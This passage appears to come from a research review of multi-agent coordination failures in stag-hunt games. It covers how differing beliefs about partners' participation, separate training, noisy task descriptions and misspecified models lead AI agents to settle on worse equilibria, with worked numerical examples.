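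*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that miscoordination can be stable when some agents rely on small samples and others on comprehensive data. It gives two reasons why small samples persist. Newcomers with little experience keep arriving, as first-time buyers do in the housing market, and people tend to trust small samples too much. In an open population of learning agents, inexperienced newcomers would keep arriving even if no agent trusted small samples too much.

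### Beliefs about what others believe

The agents can fail even if each knows the true number. Suppose q is 0.8 and all four know it, but each thinks the others believe it is 0.4. Each then expects the others to play safe, and so plays safe too. They earn 0.4 instead of 0.896, and each sees the others behave as it expected.

Game theory usually excludes such cases by assuming a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Systems built by different developers may not share a prior. The difficulty of choosing compatible starting beliefs is called the prior selection problem.

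Differing beliefs can lead an agent to make a threat that fails. Suppose one agent has bound itself to carry out a threat if its target refuses to pay, and the target will pay only if it thinks this commitment is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. The threatener thinks the target's estimate is 80 per cent, but it is actually 30 per cent. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and both suffer the worst outcome. With a common prior, the threatener would have known that the threat would fail and would not have made it.

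Only part of this carries over to the number of agents. Agreement is enough to prevent the failed threat, but in a stag hunt agents can agree on the correct q and still play safe, because both equilibria remain. Beliefs about attendance should be easier to align, because an estimate of q can be checked against a log of who was present, while a target may never find out whether a threatener was committed. The target of a threat also has a reason to misstate its beliefs, but an agent that plays safe gains nothing by misleading the others, because it earns 0.4 whatever they do.

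#### Agents that trained apart

The closest experiments on separately trained agents concern disagreement about fairness. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, used a game in which two agents each choose between two options. If both choose the first, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. The agents play repeatedly, so they can alternate between the options.

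Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs of agents with LOLA, a method that takes account of how the partner will learn. Agents that had trained together averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34. When they were paired with agents from different training runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. Each run had found a good arrangement, but the arrangements were often incompatible. With a second method, they trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to avoid inequality. Agents with the same aim did well together even if they came from different runs, but agents with different aims got nothing.

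In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) gave agents a set of acceptable aims instead of one. An agent that detects its partner pursuing a different aim picks again from its own set. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. However, a flexible agent ends up giving way to an inflexible one.

All these agents had the same correct model of the game. Stastny and colleagues say that reasonable agents may also differ in their beliefs, but leave such disagreements to future work. Their results for the prisoner's dilemma seem reassuring at first, because agents from different runs cooperated well when there was only one obvious way to cooperate. A stag hunt also has only one best outcome when q is high enough.

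But the methods in these experiments were designed to produce cooperation, and ordinary independent learners can settle on the worse equilibrium. In the four-agent game, a team with two agents trained at q = 0.9 and two at 0.8 fails in the same way as the team with mixed beliefs, even though all four agents would prefer the same outcome. A mismatch in Stastny and colleagues' game leaves both sides with nothing, whereas in a stag hunt the agents that play safe get no less than they are used to.

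Flexibility is less dangerous in a stag hunt. An agent willing to take either action cannot be exploited, because a partner that plays safe gains nothing when the flexible agent tries to hunt stag. The flexible agent still loses 0.4 on each failed attempt, so it has to decide how often to try.

### Agents that see different versions of the task

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to studying differing beliefs. Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. Research on it normally assumes that both agents know the task exactly and know that the other does too. Anwar and colleagues instead gave each agent its own inaccurate description of the task. The agents still knew how tasks vary and how the inaccuracies arise, much like the players with noisy signals in De Sinopoli and colleagues' model.

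The inaccuracies concerned a different feature in each setting:

- **Levers.** Two agents each pull one of three levers and receive its reward if they choose the same one. Otherwise they lose 2. Each sees the rewards with its own random error. In a longer version they play 16 rounds and see each other's previous choice.
- **Mines.** Two agents search a grid for mines, which pay only if both stand on the same one. Neither knows in advance how fast its partner moves, and both see the rewards inexactly.
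- **Matching squares.** Two agents on either side of a barrier must stand on corresponding squares and guess each other's secret token. Squares further from the barrier pay more but are harder to see. Neither agent knows exactly how far its partner can see.

To train agents for this, Anwar and colleagues treated the true task as a hidden part of the world and each agent's description as a private observation of it, so that existing methods for zero-shot coordination could apply. The agents train on many tasks, with many different errors in the descriptions, and in the two grid settings they also practise with a varied population of partners.

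Agents trained only with their own partner did well with that partner but generally badly with others. Training on inaccurate descriptions made agents compatible with strangers whose descriptions were as inaccurate as their own. But when one agent had much better information than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. When training also varied the size of the partner's errors, the better-informed agent could lead. In the 16-round lever game, an agent that saw the rewards exactly and one that saw them very poorly did about as well together as two that saw them exactly. The main comparisons use only two trained agents for each type of error, so small differences may be due to chance.

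This leadership requires several rounds and broader training for both agents. In the single-round lever game, the broader training made almost no difference because the agents had no way to pass on what they knew. Giving it to only one of the two agents also brought little benefit. In a stag hunt, an agent with reliable information about attendance would probably face the same limits. It could show by its own choices that enough agents were present, but only to partners that could see those choices and had learned what they meant.

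Anwar and colleagues also trained agents on the wrong distribution of tasks. In the repeated lever game, assuming that all reward values were equally likely worked about as well as using the true distribution. All three levers have the same distribution, so the same lever looks best under either assumption. But in a stag hunt, a wrong distribution of group sizes can change which action looks best.

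They varied the number of agents in the lever game, training groups of up to five. Coordination got worse as the group grew, even when every agent saw the exact rewards, and training did not succeed for groups larger than five. But each experiment fixed the group size, and the agents were not unsure about it. Their formal method also keeps the set of agents fixed. It could represent absence by keeping every potential agent in the game and giving some of them actions that have no effect, but they did not try this.

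None of the three settings offers a safe action. Even the mine that always pays a small, known reward in a fixed place needs both agents. Slow agents did better in this setting after training with faster partners. They had learned to use the richer mines when they found them and to go to the small one otherwise.

### How large the losses can be

Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, ask how much worse off agents can be than they expected when each plans with a slightly different model of the same game. Each agent chooses a level of effort. Each unit of effort earns the agent an outside benefit plus an amount that depends on the efforts of the agents linked to it, and the agent's payoff is these earnings minus a penalty that rises with the square of its effort. Every agent computes the equilibrium of the game as it sees it and plays its own part in that equilibrium.

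However small the difference between the agents' models, and however large a loss we choose, there is provably a game in which every agent falls short of its expectations by more than that loss. Most games are not so sensitive. The danger is greatest when each agent's effort encourages the others' so strongly that efforts come close to growing without limit.

Ferguson and colleagues assume that all agents agree on who is in the game. Their result can still cover beliefs about participation, because payoffs in their model rise in proportion to the others' efforts. A partner who is active with probability q therefore has the same average effect as one who is always active but whose link is q times as strong. Agents that disagree about q then disagree about the strength of the links, and Ferguson and colleagues solve that case exactly.

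In an example with two agents, both are always active and the outside benefit is 1 per unit of effort. A knows this, but B thinks that each is active 90 per cent of the time and that A thinks so too.

| Strength of the link | Each earns if both are right | A earns when B is wrong | B earns when B is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 50.0 | 7.4 | 38.8 |

B's mistake lowers A's payoff by about 9 per cent with a weak link and by 85 per cent with a strong one, where B puts in only about half the effort A expected. In both rows the agent with the correct belief loses more than the agent with the wrong one, just as the pessimist in the stag hunt kept its safe payoff while its partners failed.

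Ferguson and colleagues also give an upper bound for this case, but as printed, it omits the size of the outside benefit. In the example with the strong link, doubling that benefit quadruples A's shortfall, which then exceeds the bound, so their exact formula is safer to use.

These games have a single equilibrium, and the agents do not learn after they start. The result therefore shows how far a disagreement about numbers can push agents from an equilibrium, but not which of two equilibria they would reach. In a stag hunt, the payoff table limits the loss, and the danger is that a small disagreement will move the group from one equilibrium to the other.

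### Whether wrong beliefs die out

Agents with wrong beliefs need not disappear over time, even if designers replace those that earn little. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) study a population in which two groups interpret their experience through different models, and the model whose holders earn more spreads. They show that in some games a false model can invade a population that holds the true one. For example, agents that wrongly think the outcome depends only on their own action may stick to a course that leads well-informed opponents to adjust in the agents' favour. He and Libgober also find that a false model can do badly while it is rare and well once it is common, because the data its holders see, and so the beliefs they form, depend on whom they meet.

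Their agents meet in pairs and can tell which group a partner belongs to, so the theorems do not apply directly to a stag hunt with hidden attendance. But the four-agent game depends on numbers in a simpler way. Suppose groups form at random from a large pool, with q = 0.6. Some agents are pessimists who always play safe, and the rest know the true q and take the risky action. The informed agents earn more if pessimists make up less than about 28 per cent of the pool. Above that share, the pessimists earn more, and replacing the lowest earners would spread the wrong belief. Once everyone plays safe, all agents earn 0.4 whatever they believe, so selection favours neither belief.
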